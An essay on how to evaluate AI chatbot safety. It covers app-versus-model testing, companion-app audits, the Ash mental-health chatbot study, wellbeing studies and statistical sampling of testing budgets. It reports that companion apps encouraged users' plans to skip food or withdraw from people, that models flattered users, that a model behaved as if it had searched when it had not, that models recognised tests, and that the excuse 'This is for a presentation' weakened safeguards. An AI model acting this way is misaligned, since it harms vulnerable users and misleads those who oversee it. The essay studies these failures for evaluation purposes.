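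The ranking of the seven systems carried over only partly, with an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on a test where all seven scored between 92% and 96%. A test of the model can therefore tell a good system from a bad one, but it doesn't help in choosing between two good ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate the apps by adding system prompts that people had published online. For the five systems they could test this way, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that the apps and APIs used exactly the same models, and the McGill team had the same problem with ChatGPT.

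### Simulated users on Replika

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used nine simulated users to test how Replika, a finished companion app, treats people in difficulty. Eight of the users had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable description of each user, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the users' messages. A second program checked each message and triggered a new one if it was out of character.

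The simulated users first made small talk with Replika so that it would not treat them as strangers. They then acted out scenarios such as hiding an eating disorder or drinking to cope with flashbacks. GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful.

Harmful replies were usually supportive. About 91% of all replies encouraged or echoed the user, and 72% of such replies were harmful when the user had announced a risky plan. Replika promised to help one user stick to a plan to skip food for a day, and told another user, who was withdrawing from people, that they needed nobody else.

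| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: making up for having eaten | 62.5% |
| Trauma: drinking or drug use | 56.2% |
| Depression: withdrawing from people | 46.9% |
| Incel: violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Depression: active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety: all four specific scenarios | 0% |

An evaluator who tested only explicit suicidal statements would have given Replika a perfect score. Any short list of prompts risks a similarly misleading result, for an app or a model, because companies have good reason to train their products on the best-known emergencies first.

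The rates for single scenarios are rough. The percentages imply that each scenario involving depression, trauma or an eating disorder had about 32 replies, from just two conversations. The classifier agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 replies, but a program that called every reply harmless would have agreed on about 85% if those replies had the same share of harmful ones as the whole set.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with the same users and scenarios, and 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful. The difference between the two apps probably comes from the products, since the users were the same and the difference is too large for chance to be a good explanation. But there is no matching result for the model behind either app, so Replika might have made its model safer or more dangerous. Liao and colleagues tested bare models, but their results aren't comparable because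 they used other scenarios and counted unsafe conversations rather than harmful replies.

### How much a base model's score is worth

How useful a base model's safety score is for judging an app depends on what the app maker did to the model. If the app sends a persona to an unmodified model and adds little else, the score is a reasonable first guide. An evaluator could expect a very unsafe model to make an unsafe app, though not one with the same failure rate. After role-play fine-tuning, a good score is much weaker evidence that the app is safe, because the fine-tuning may have removed the safeguards the score measured. A bad score is still a warning unless the app has a filter as strict as Meta AI's.

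Evaluators can sometimes learn more about an app by testing a copy of it than by relying on the base model's score. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends this only when the copy is likely to match the real app closely. Its example is the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo, whose base model is public and whose system prompt users may be able to extract. Even then, it advises against using a copy to test anything that the real product's filters are meant to catch. Most companion apps don't disclose their models, so evaluators are unlikely to be able to copy them closely enough.

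To settle the question, researchers could test several open-weight base models, each in four versions: unchanged, with a persona, with role-play fine-tuning, and with both. They would also fine-tune a fifth version on the same amount of ordinary conversation, to separate the effect of role-play from that of fine-tuning in general. The same simulated users would talk to every version for one, 20 and 100 turns. Some would be hostile, but most would write as real customers do.

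The researchers would then run the same conversations on finished apps, perhaps five for each of four base models. If all five apps on one model gave harmful replies 10% to 15% of the time, and all five on another did so 50% to 55% of the time, evaluators could test mostly base models. If the apps on every model ranged from 10% to 55%, evaluators could learn almost nothing about an app from its base model and would have to test the apps.

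University researchers could do the first part now, since they can download and fine-tune the models. For the second part, they would need app makers to disclose which version of which model each app uses.

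## Whether test scores predict harm to users

A test of the finished app examines the right system, but its score is still only a count of bad replies. An unsafe reply in a test, an unsafe reply to a real user and an injury to that user are three different events. A short formula connects them:

*harms per conversation = share of conversations that are risky × share of those that get an unsafe reply × share of unsafe replies that injure someone*

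A safety test estimates how often a system replies unsafely in risky conversations, and only if its prompts resemble the ones users have. Suppose app A gives an unsafe reply in 20% of its conversations with people in crisis, and app B in 5%. If one in 1,000 of A's conversations involves a crisis and one in 50 of B's does, A fails in 0.02% of all its conversations and B in 0.1%. B scores better on the test but fails five times as often per conversation. Something like this could happen if people in crisis make up a larger share of users on companion apps than on general assistants.

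The formula leaves out any good the app does. It also leaves out harm that builds up through replies that are each acceptable.

### Tests built from real messages

Evaluators who invent prompts have to guess how people in trouble write. Reiter has seen real patients behave differently from people pretending to be patients, and points out that real patients care much more about the information. One remedy is to take prompts from real conversations.

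Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took the test messages for *EUDAIMONIA* from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. They looked for opening messages that had led ChatGPT to flatter the user, claim feelings, hide that it was an AI, or otherwise encourage attachment. The test has 969 messages, including 322 exactly as users typed them. The other 647 are WildChat messages that language models rewrote to make a bad reply more likely, while keeping the topic and tone.

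The rewritten messages are convincing. Seven annotators who had to pick the real message from a pair were right only 29% of the time. But some models' scores depended on which kind of message they received. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.4 broke the rules at similar rates on the real messages, in 33.5% and 32.1% of checks. On the rewritten ones, Claude's rate fell to 26.5% and GPT-5.4's rose to 35.6%.

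Over all the messages, Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate among 26 models, at 13.8%. The open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models had rates of around 60%, which is a bad sign for companion apps that use them unmodified. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations, kept private so that developers can't train on them. The ranking was similar (a correlation of 0.73), but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th.

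Even when a test uses real wording, its score doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves in real use. The filters found 1,047 suitable candidates among 1.4 million English prompts, about one in 1,300, and every message in the final test had provoked a bad reply from at least one older model. Grok's 13.8% is therefore its failure rate on messages chosen because they tend to provoke bad replies. Huang and colleagues add that a violation is a behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not a demonstrated harm.

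Clinicians can also write realistic prompts. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. The six models Mpathic tested generally handled explicit risk better than hints, much as Replika did with its simulated users. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models, so it has a financial interest in the results.

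### Forecasting replies in real use

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checked whether tests predict what a model does after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. After the release, the same grader checked the model's replies to real users. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series.

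The researchers compared this method with the "Challenging Prompts" in OpenAI's system cards, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. These percentages match 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so the comparison may cover only 13 cases. Even so, 54% is a poor result for a type of test that OpenAI publishes as evidence of safety.

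For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

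Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The share for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

Outside evaluators mostly can't use the full version of this method because they generally have no access to private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat data instead and correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but the conversations came from ChatGPT users in 2023 and 2024 and may be a worse guide to a companion app. *AICompanionBench* (2026) collects 2,123 interactions with AI companions, but they average only 378 characters, far too short to show how a relationship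 develops.

### An audit of a mental-health chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) combined standard tests of Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental-health support, with an audit of its real use. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth had research funding from it. The paper says that the funders had no role in the study, but it is still best read as a company's assessment of its own product.

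In one test, the researchers put 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to Ash and six general-purpose models, 100 times each. They then added "This is for a presentation", an excuse that can weaken a model's safeguards. An automated judge classified the replies as potentially harmful or not.

| Model | Harmful replies to the original prompt | Harmful replies after the excuse |
|---|---|---|
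| Ash | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.2% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 68.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives the general models' range as 18% to 52%, but its detailed results put DeepSeek V3 at 17.2%.)

Ash did best both times, but five words moved DeepSeek V3 from second place to fifth. On two other tests, one of blunt requests and one of attempts to get around refusals, all seven models scored close to 100%. An evaluator could therefore report that the models were equally safe or that one was eight times as dangerous as another, depending on the test.

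A model can also have a low rate of harmful replies because it avoids questions. When someone asked for the best online resources for a person with suicidal thoughts, Ash gave a direct answer 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the other models. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this reticence could reflect either careful judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

The audit covered 20,000 conversations drawn at random from users who had agreed to share data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier, which displays a banner with crisis resources, had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. In the other three, which were about self-injury,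 the user got none.

The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800, but the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk, so the chatbot could not have failed in those. A rate of 3 in 80, or 3.75%, better describes how often the chatbot failed when the classifier had missed a real risk. Both figures cover only conversations that the language model had flagged.

Real conversations provided evidence that the standard prompts could not. One user had a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. The classifier missed some of these messages, but the chatbot understood them and offered crisis resources. In one of the three failures, the product broke its safety rule, but the user left feedback saying that the conversation had made an urge to self-harm go away.

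The study can't show that Ash's good test score predicted its behaviour with users. The tests used the bare models, without the classifier, whereas the audit covered the finished product. Nobody audited real conversations with the other six models in the same way. Researchers would need test scores and failure rates from real use for several products to find out whether better scores mean fewer failures.

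### Six out of six, and the rule of three

Psychologists read another 600 conversations, drawn at random from the 20,000, to look for cases the flagging might have missed. They did not know which ones the software had flagged. They found six involving suicide or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

A much less reliable chatbot could also have scored six out of six. If it gave crisis resources only 54% of the time, it would have about a 2.5% chance (0.54⁶) of six successes in a row. The usual 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it runs from 54% to 100%. The data are therefore compatible with Ash failing to give crisis resources to up to 46% of people at risk.

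A quick way to interpret a run without failures is the rule of three. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of *p* for which that chance is 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean record in 100 cases is thus compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and in 1,000 cases with up to 0.3%. (The approximation is poor for very small samples such as six.)

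Stamatis and colleagues apply the rule to all 600 conversations and get an upper limit of 0.5%. That limit is correct for the failure rate across all conversations, but 594 of the 600 people had shown no sign of risk. The chance that Ash would fail a suicidal user could be 90 times as high.

To show that a chatbot fails fewer than 1% of people at risk, evaluators would need about 300 cases involving a risk, with no failures. If 1% of conversations involve a risk, as in this sample, psychologists would have to read about 30,000 conversations to find that many. Software that flags risky conversations reduces the reading, but only if it misses few real cases, and someone has to check that by reading conversations it did not flag. A small app may not have enough conversations for this test.

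### From replies to people

Researchers have to follow users to learn how chatbots affect them. Users may still be unsafe after a chatbot shows them crisis resources, and bad replies don't always cause injury.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

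The chatbot behaved differently across conditions, but the researchers detected no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, had reported effects of voice and topic. Evaluators may therefore measure differences in a chatbot's replies that have no measurable effect on its users within a month. The study did not compare safe replies with dangerous ones, and with about 109 people in each of the nine combinations, it could have missed small effects. Because everyone used a chatbot, it also can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

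People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already doing worse may have used it more, which researchers call reverse causation. For example, if 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use a companion app that has no effect on anyone, the app will have 100 lonely users and 80 who are not. About 56% of its users will be lonely, compared with 12% of everyone else.

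Following people over time helps show whether chatbot use lowers wellbeing, because a cause has to come before its effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavier use in the first survey predicted heavier use in the second, and people who were using chatbots heavily by then spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. Heavier use in the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing in the second.

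Zhang and colleagues interpret this as consistent with chatbots displacing human company. But they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey. Depression in the eighth month might have led someone to withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot, and the data would look the same. The indirect effects were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 on a standardised scale. The 63% who did not answer the second survey may have fared differently from those who did.

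Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries for 12 months to test whether chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts chatbot use. When they measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Lonely people may turn to chatbots and become somewhat lonelier, but the evidence that they become lonelier depends on a single question, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

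Another approach is to compare how users change with how similar people who don't use AI companions change. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) did this for the year before and the year after people first mentioned using one. Afterwards, users expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but also focused more on other people. The comparison removes differences that stay constant, such as a naturally gloomy temperament. But if a divorce both distressed someone and led them to download the app, the app could still appear to have caused the distress, unless the study matched that person with someone else who was getting divorced.

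Some of the best evidence for benefits comes from experiments, where reverse causation is not a problem. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students assigned a wellness companion gained in wellbeing compared with students who were not. But in another study, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with another student did. (The pairs of students had briefly met beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.)

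These studies mostly measure average effects, which can hide rare, severe harms. If an app slightly cheered up 9,999 people and contributed to the suicide of one, a trial with 1,000 participants would probably find only the benefit. Studies of wellbeing therefore can't rule out that apps contributed to the deaths, as lawsuits allege, and those deaths don't show that the typical user is worse off.

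### Linking scores to outcomes

There appears to be no published study that compares products' safety scores with the complaints, incidents or health outcomes of their users. Nobody can currently say whether apps that do better on a benchmark injure fewer people, or how many fewer.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) comes closest to predicting harm to users from test scores. It tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in mental-health scenarios involving American adolescents, then weighted the failure rates by an estimate of how many adolescents might be exposed. The result measures potential harm and is useful for deciding which failures to deal with first, but the paper states that it does not estimate how many people were harmed.

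Better prompts alone won't make test scores predict harm to users. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish that what it measures matches the real outcome, so someone has to observe that outcome.

A first study could use the existing scores of 16 character platforms on the same 5,000 questions. It would also need usage figures and an injury count for each platform, collected in the same way for all of them, as NEISS does for household products. With only 16 platforms, the rank correlation between scores and harm rates would have to be about 0.5 or more to be statistically significant. Analysts would also have to allow for some platforms attracting more people who are already in crisis.

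For some harms, researchers could test directly whether a chatbot's behaviour affects users by changing that behaviour and following the users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked for five to ten minutes every weekday to models adjusted to seek a relationship more or less strongly. Researchers could use the same design to test whether people become less dependent on models that score lower for flattery or emotional manipulation. They could not ethically use it to study suicide, because they would have to assign people in crisis to a chatbot that they expected to fail them.

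## How to divide a testing budget between systems

Evaluators have to divide their time and money between systems before anyone has linked test scores to injuries. Survey statisticians can help, but only after the evaluators decide what they want to learn. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* (Rebecq and Merly-Alpa, 2018) cites a classic rule for business surveys, "one objective, one sample". An evaluator who wants to estimate how often chatbots harm people needs a different sample from one who wants to prevent the next injury.

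### Three samples from the same numbers

In the invented example of 100 million hours of chatbot use, general assistants cause 1 harm per million hours, companion apps 10, and uncensored models 30. An evaluator could divide a sample of those hours among the three classes in at least three sensible ways.

| Class of system | By share of use | By share of harm | For the most precise overall harm rate |
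|---|---|---|---|
| General assistants | 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Companion apps | 8% | 35% | 20% |
| Uncensored models | 2% | 26% | 9% |

Sampling by use fairly represents what people ordinarily encounter when they use a chatbot. It is a poor way to study harm, because only 2% of the sample would come from the uncensored models that cause 26% of it. Sampling by harm corrects that, but puts 61% of the effort into systems that account for a tenth of all use.

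The last column is for someone who wants a single figure, the harm rate over all systems, with as little sampling error as possible. If every observation costs the same, the best division is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934:

*share of the sample ∝ W × √(p(1 − p))*

*W* is the class's share of use, and *p* is its harm rate, the chance that one hour of use leads to a harm, so 1 per million is 0.000001. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the observations in a class vary when an evaluator records each hour as 1 (harm) or 0 (no harm). The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the evaluator divides each class's product by the total for all three. The products here are 0.00090, 0.00025 and 0.00011, which give shares of 71%, 20% and 9%.

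A class of systems should get more of the sample if it is large, because an error in its failure rate then has more effect on the overall figure. It should also get more if its results are hard to predict. If a chatbot always failed or never failed, the standard deviation of its results would be zero, and one test would reveal its rate. The standard deviation is largest when a system fails half the time.

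Harms are so rare in this example that 1 − *p* is almost exactly 1, so the formula simplifies to *W*√*p*, which is proportional to the square root of a class's share of use multiplied by its share of harm. Neyman allocation therefore falls between the sample divided by use and the sample divided by harm, each of which takes only one of those shares into account.

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives a formula for how much precision either evaluator would lose. It is the sum, across classes, of the best share squared divided by the share actually used. Sampling by use and sampling by harm both come to 1.44, so either evaluator would need 44% more observations to match the precision of the best sample. Averaging their two plans gives shares of 65%, 21% and 14%, which come to 1.03. An equal split between the classes comes to 1.67.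 *Stratified Sampling*, a set of lecture notes, explains that researchers often choose an equal split anyway when they want to compare groups, and accept a less precise overall figure.

A split close to the best one needs few extra observations because precision hardly changes near the optimum, a property that Rebecq and Merly-Alpa call "flatness". France's statistics office often simply averages a Neyman allocation and one based on size. Flatness helps AI evaluators because they don't know the harm rates. Suppose the true rates were 2 for companion apps and 3 for uncensored models, instead of 10 and 30. The best split would be 86%, 11% and 3%, but an evaluator who used 71%, 20% and 9% would need only 11% more observations for the same precision.

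The number of observations needed is a bigger obstacle. Estimating a rate of 2.3 harms per million hours with a typical error of a tenth of that rate would take about 30 million hours of use, even with the best sample. Only a surveillance system or a company with logs could observe that much. Testers can measure something more common, such as unsafe replies. If these appeared in 1% of conversations with assistants, 10% with companion apps and 30% with uncensored models, about 2,850 conversations would give the same relative precision. The best split would barely change, with 73% of conversations going to assistants, 20% to companion apps and 7% to uncensored models. Companion apps would get about 560 conversations, enough to judge them as a class. But there are 489 of these apps, so each would get about one conversation, which is too few to judge any one app.

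But observations don't all cost the same. Statistics Poland's *Neyman allocation* gives the standard adjustment, which divides each class's share by the square root of its cost per observation. If a conversation with a companion app cost four times as much as an observation in any other class, companion apps would get 11% of the observations instead of 20%, but would still take up 33% of the money.

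### Every large product, and a draw from the rest

Within a class, evaluators have to pick particular products. One standard method is sampling with probability proportional to size, in which bigger products have a better chance of selection:

*chance of selection = number of products to pick × product's share of use*

An evaluator who picks ten products with chances proportional to their use would give a product with 2% of all use a 20% chance of being picked. The results then need no weighting. If three of the ten products have no crisis response, about 30% of use takes place in products without one.

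The formula can give very large products a selection probability above 100%. A product with 80% of use, for example, would have an 800% chance of selection. SAS's statistical software therefore lets users select the largest units with certainty, according to its guide *PPS Sampling without Replacement*. National statistics offices have the same problem with businesses, because a few big companies account for much of the economy. They usually survey every one of those companies, a group that *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (Hidiroglou, 2025) calls a "take-all" stratum, and draw samples from "take-some" strata for the rest. For chatbots, a take-all stratum would certainly contain ChatGPT and probably the other leading assistants, the biggest character platforms and a few companion apps.

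Choosing systems in proportion to use can leave out small products entirely. If the 440 smallest companion apps together account for 5% of companion-app use, ten picks made this way would include an average of 0.5 apps from that group. To learn about these apps, an evaluator has to draw a separate random sample from them.

Testing twenty small apps chosen at random would be useful. If one in ten small apps has a serious fault, such as sexual role-play with accounts registered to children, a sample of twenty has an 88% chance of including at least one app with that fault. If only one in a hundred has it, the chance falls to 18%. A small random sample is a good way to find common faults, but complaints are a better guide to the single worst app.

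The list that evaluators sample from needs constant updating. Statistics Canada adds new businesses from tax and payroll records, and removes a simple business after 12 months without payments to the tax agency. Hidiroglou describes a problem with removing closed businesses. Survey staff learn of closures mainly when they try to contact businesses, so they find more closures inside the sample than outside it.

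Companion apps disappear often enough to affect the estimate. If 3 of the 20 sampled apps no longer exist, about 15% of the other small apps have probably gone too, so the 17 survivors represent around 374 live apps. An evaluator who replaced the missing three and still scaled the results up to 440 apps would overstate the problem.

### Changing the plan as results arrive

Nobody knows the failure rates before testing starts, so a sensible evaluator begins with a rough split and revises it. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, describe how to choose where each new observation should go. After *n* observations in a class, one more reduces the uncertainty in the overall estimate in proportion to:

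*W² × p(1 − p) / (n(n + 1))*

The evaluator makes the next observation on the system for which this figure is largest. The figure falls quickly because its denominator grows from 110 after ten observations to 10,100 after a hundred. The 101st conversation with ChatGPT is therefore worth about a ninetieth as much as the 11th. This is a strong reason to move on from a system that others have tested thoroughly, provided that their results still apply to the current version.

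This method can go badly wrong when it relies on early results. If an assistant fails in 1% of conversations, ten trial conversations have about a 90% chance of showing no failures. The estimated variation would then be zero, and an evaluator who relied on that estimate would never test the assistant again. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025), a paper about checking medical charts, warns that the estimates are volatile while samples are small and that the formula can cut a group's next sample to zero.

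Morikawa and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing a random value for each class's variation from the range that the results so far allow. A class with few observations has a wide range, so the value drawn is sometimes high and the class is tested again. In a trial on a real data set of online comments, this method came within about 8% of the best possible result. Methods that relied on the early estimates could do more than ten times worse when they started from small samples. A simpler precaution is to guarantee every class a minimum number of tests.

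Evaluators who care more about finding faults than measuring them will want to test the worst products first. Tax inspectors have long faced the same temptation. The American tax agency, the IRS, audits about 15,000 returns a year at random to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and separately audits suspicious-looking returns to collect money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used nine years of the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year to audit.

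| Choice of returns | Unpaid tax found | Error in the estimate for all taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| The same, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |

Auditing the most likely offenders found more than three times as much money as random audits, but gave a poor estimate of how honest everyone else was. Keeping a tenth of the audits random cut the error in that estimate, averaged over repeated simulations, by almost two-thirds, and the loss of revenue was within the margin of error.

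Chatbot tests produce noisier evidence than tax audits, and a tenth may be the wrong fraction for them. But an evaluator who tests only notorious apps has the same problem as an inspector who audits only suspicious returns. Each new scandal seems to confirm the original choice, and the results can't show whether the unsuspected apps are worse.

### A catastrophe in the calculation

All these samples concern harms that already happen often enough to count. Frontier testers are more worried about a disaster that has never happened. Suppose that the 100 million hours are one year's use, causing 230 harms, and that an AI catastrophe would cause 1,000,000 harms. If every harm counts alike, the two have the same expected harm when:

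*q × 1,000,000 = 230, so q = 0.00023, or 0.023%*

Here *q* is the probability of a catastrophe in any one year, and the break-even point is about one chance in 4,300. If *q* were 0.1%, catastrophe would account for 1,000 expected harms a year, or 81% of the total. If *q* were 0.001%, catastrophe would account for 10 a year, or 4%.

The break-even point depends on the assumed amount and severity of harm. If there were a hundred times as much ordinary harm, it would rise to 2.3%. If the catastrophe killed its victims and the average ordinary harm were a hundredth as bad as a death, it would fall to 0.00023%.

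Incident databases can't show whether the yearly probability of a catastrophe is above or below 0.023%. By the rule of three, it would take about 13,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the probability is below that level, and chatbots have been in wide use for only a few years.

Dividing a testing budget has to rely partly on forecasts, and forecasters disagree widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Thirty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and the others were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the 77 answered 0.005% or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more.

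If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, those three answers would mean 5, 300 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Two well-informed people could therefore agree on the 230 ordinary harms, do the same multiplication and reach opposite conclusions about which danger was larger. (The forecasts also include laboratory accidents and attacks that involve no AI, so the part that AI evaluators could affect is smaller.)

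Much of this disagreement is about whether AI would help an attacker. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and experts' judgements to try to turn test results into a probability. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, about fifty times the 230 ordinary harms.

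The first of those suppositions can be partly tested. In a trial by Active Site, a non-profit, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, so the models gave no detectable help. The forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. After they learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

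The trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are now far behind the frontier, so it is weak evidence about today's models. It does show that experiments can change forecasters' estimates, though each changes them only modestly. The highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 200, and even the hypothetical fivefold result only about doubled the median.

For still larger disasters, the expected number of deaths is high even when the probability is tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In September 2026 their median estimate was 0.01% within 12 months. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so that estimate implies 80,000 expected deaths. If the probability were a hundred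 times lower, the expected deaths would still be 800, more than three times the harm from ordinary use.

At that point sceptics have to reject the method, because disputing the number won't help them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of inventing a figure for something so complicated. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is seriously worried about extinction, but is more sympathetic than most people who share that worry to the view that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Cotra's reason is that science is slow and strict about evidence so that people who start from different assumptions can end up agreeing.

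More testing may settle only part of this. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed debates between experts and traced one about catastrophic risk to two issues: how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence can inform both, though slowly. But in a debate about AI relationships, the experts disagreed mainly about values, such as whether contact with an AI can be worth as much as contact with a person. Someone who thinks it can will not count most attachment to a companion app as harm, and will choose a figure much lower than 230.

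Based on these forecasts, catastrophic risk seems too large for evaluators to ignore but too poorly measured to take the whole budget. Evaluators also can't divide the budget by expected harm alone, because the next test might do nothing to reduce even a huge danger.

### What the next test is worth

A simple approach is to rank products by the total harm they do and test the most harmful first. Evidence from workplace safety gives this idea some support. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency. OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random, which made it possible to measure the effect of an inspection. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

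They then estimated that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by going to the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries, and nearly that many by going to the workplaces with the most expected injuries.

The shortcut worked with *expected* injuries, which the researchers predicted with machine learning. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, explains that OSHA tends to go by past injury records, and that a workplace with a bad record isn't necessarily among the most dangerous today. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, inspectors who rely on recorded injury rates alone visit many firms that are obeying the rules, and miss firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet caused grave harm. Ranking chatbots by their entries in an incident database would repeat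 OSHA's method with much worse records.

There is another reason to expect the shortcut to do worse for AI. If every inspection prevents roughly 9% of a workplace's injuries, the workplaces with the most injuries are also the ones where inspectors prevent the most. AI products vary far more in what a test can change. Other people may already have found an assistant's main faults, and the makers of an uncensored model may not want to fix anything. The harm that a test averts depends on all of this:

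*harms averted = harms a year × chance of finding a new fault × share of harm that a fix would prevent × chance that someone makes the fix*

With some more invented numbers:

| Product | Harms a year | Chance of a new fault | Share a fix would prevent | Chance of a fix | Harms averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular assistant | 90 | 10% | 20% | 90% | 1.6 |
| Uncensored model | 60 | 90% | 30% | 2% | 0.3 |
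| Companion app | 30 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 2.7 |

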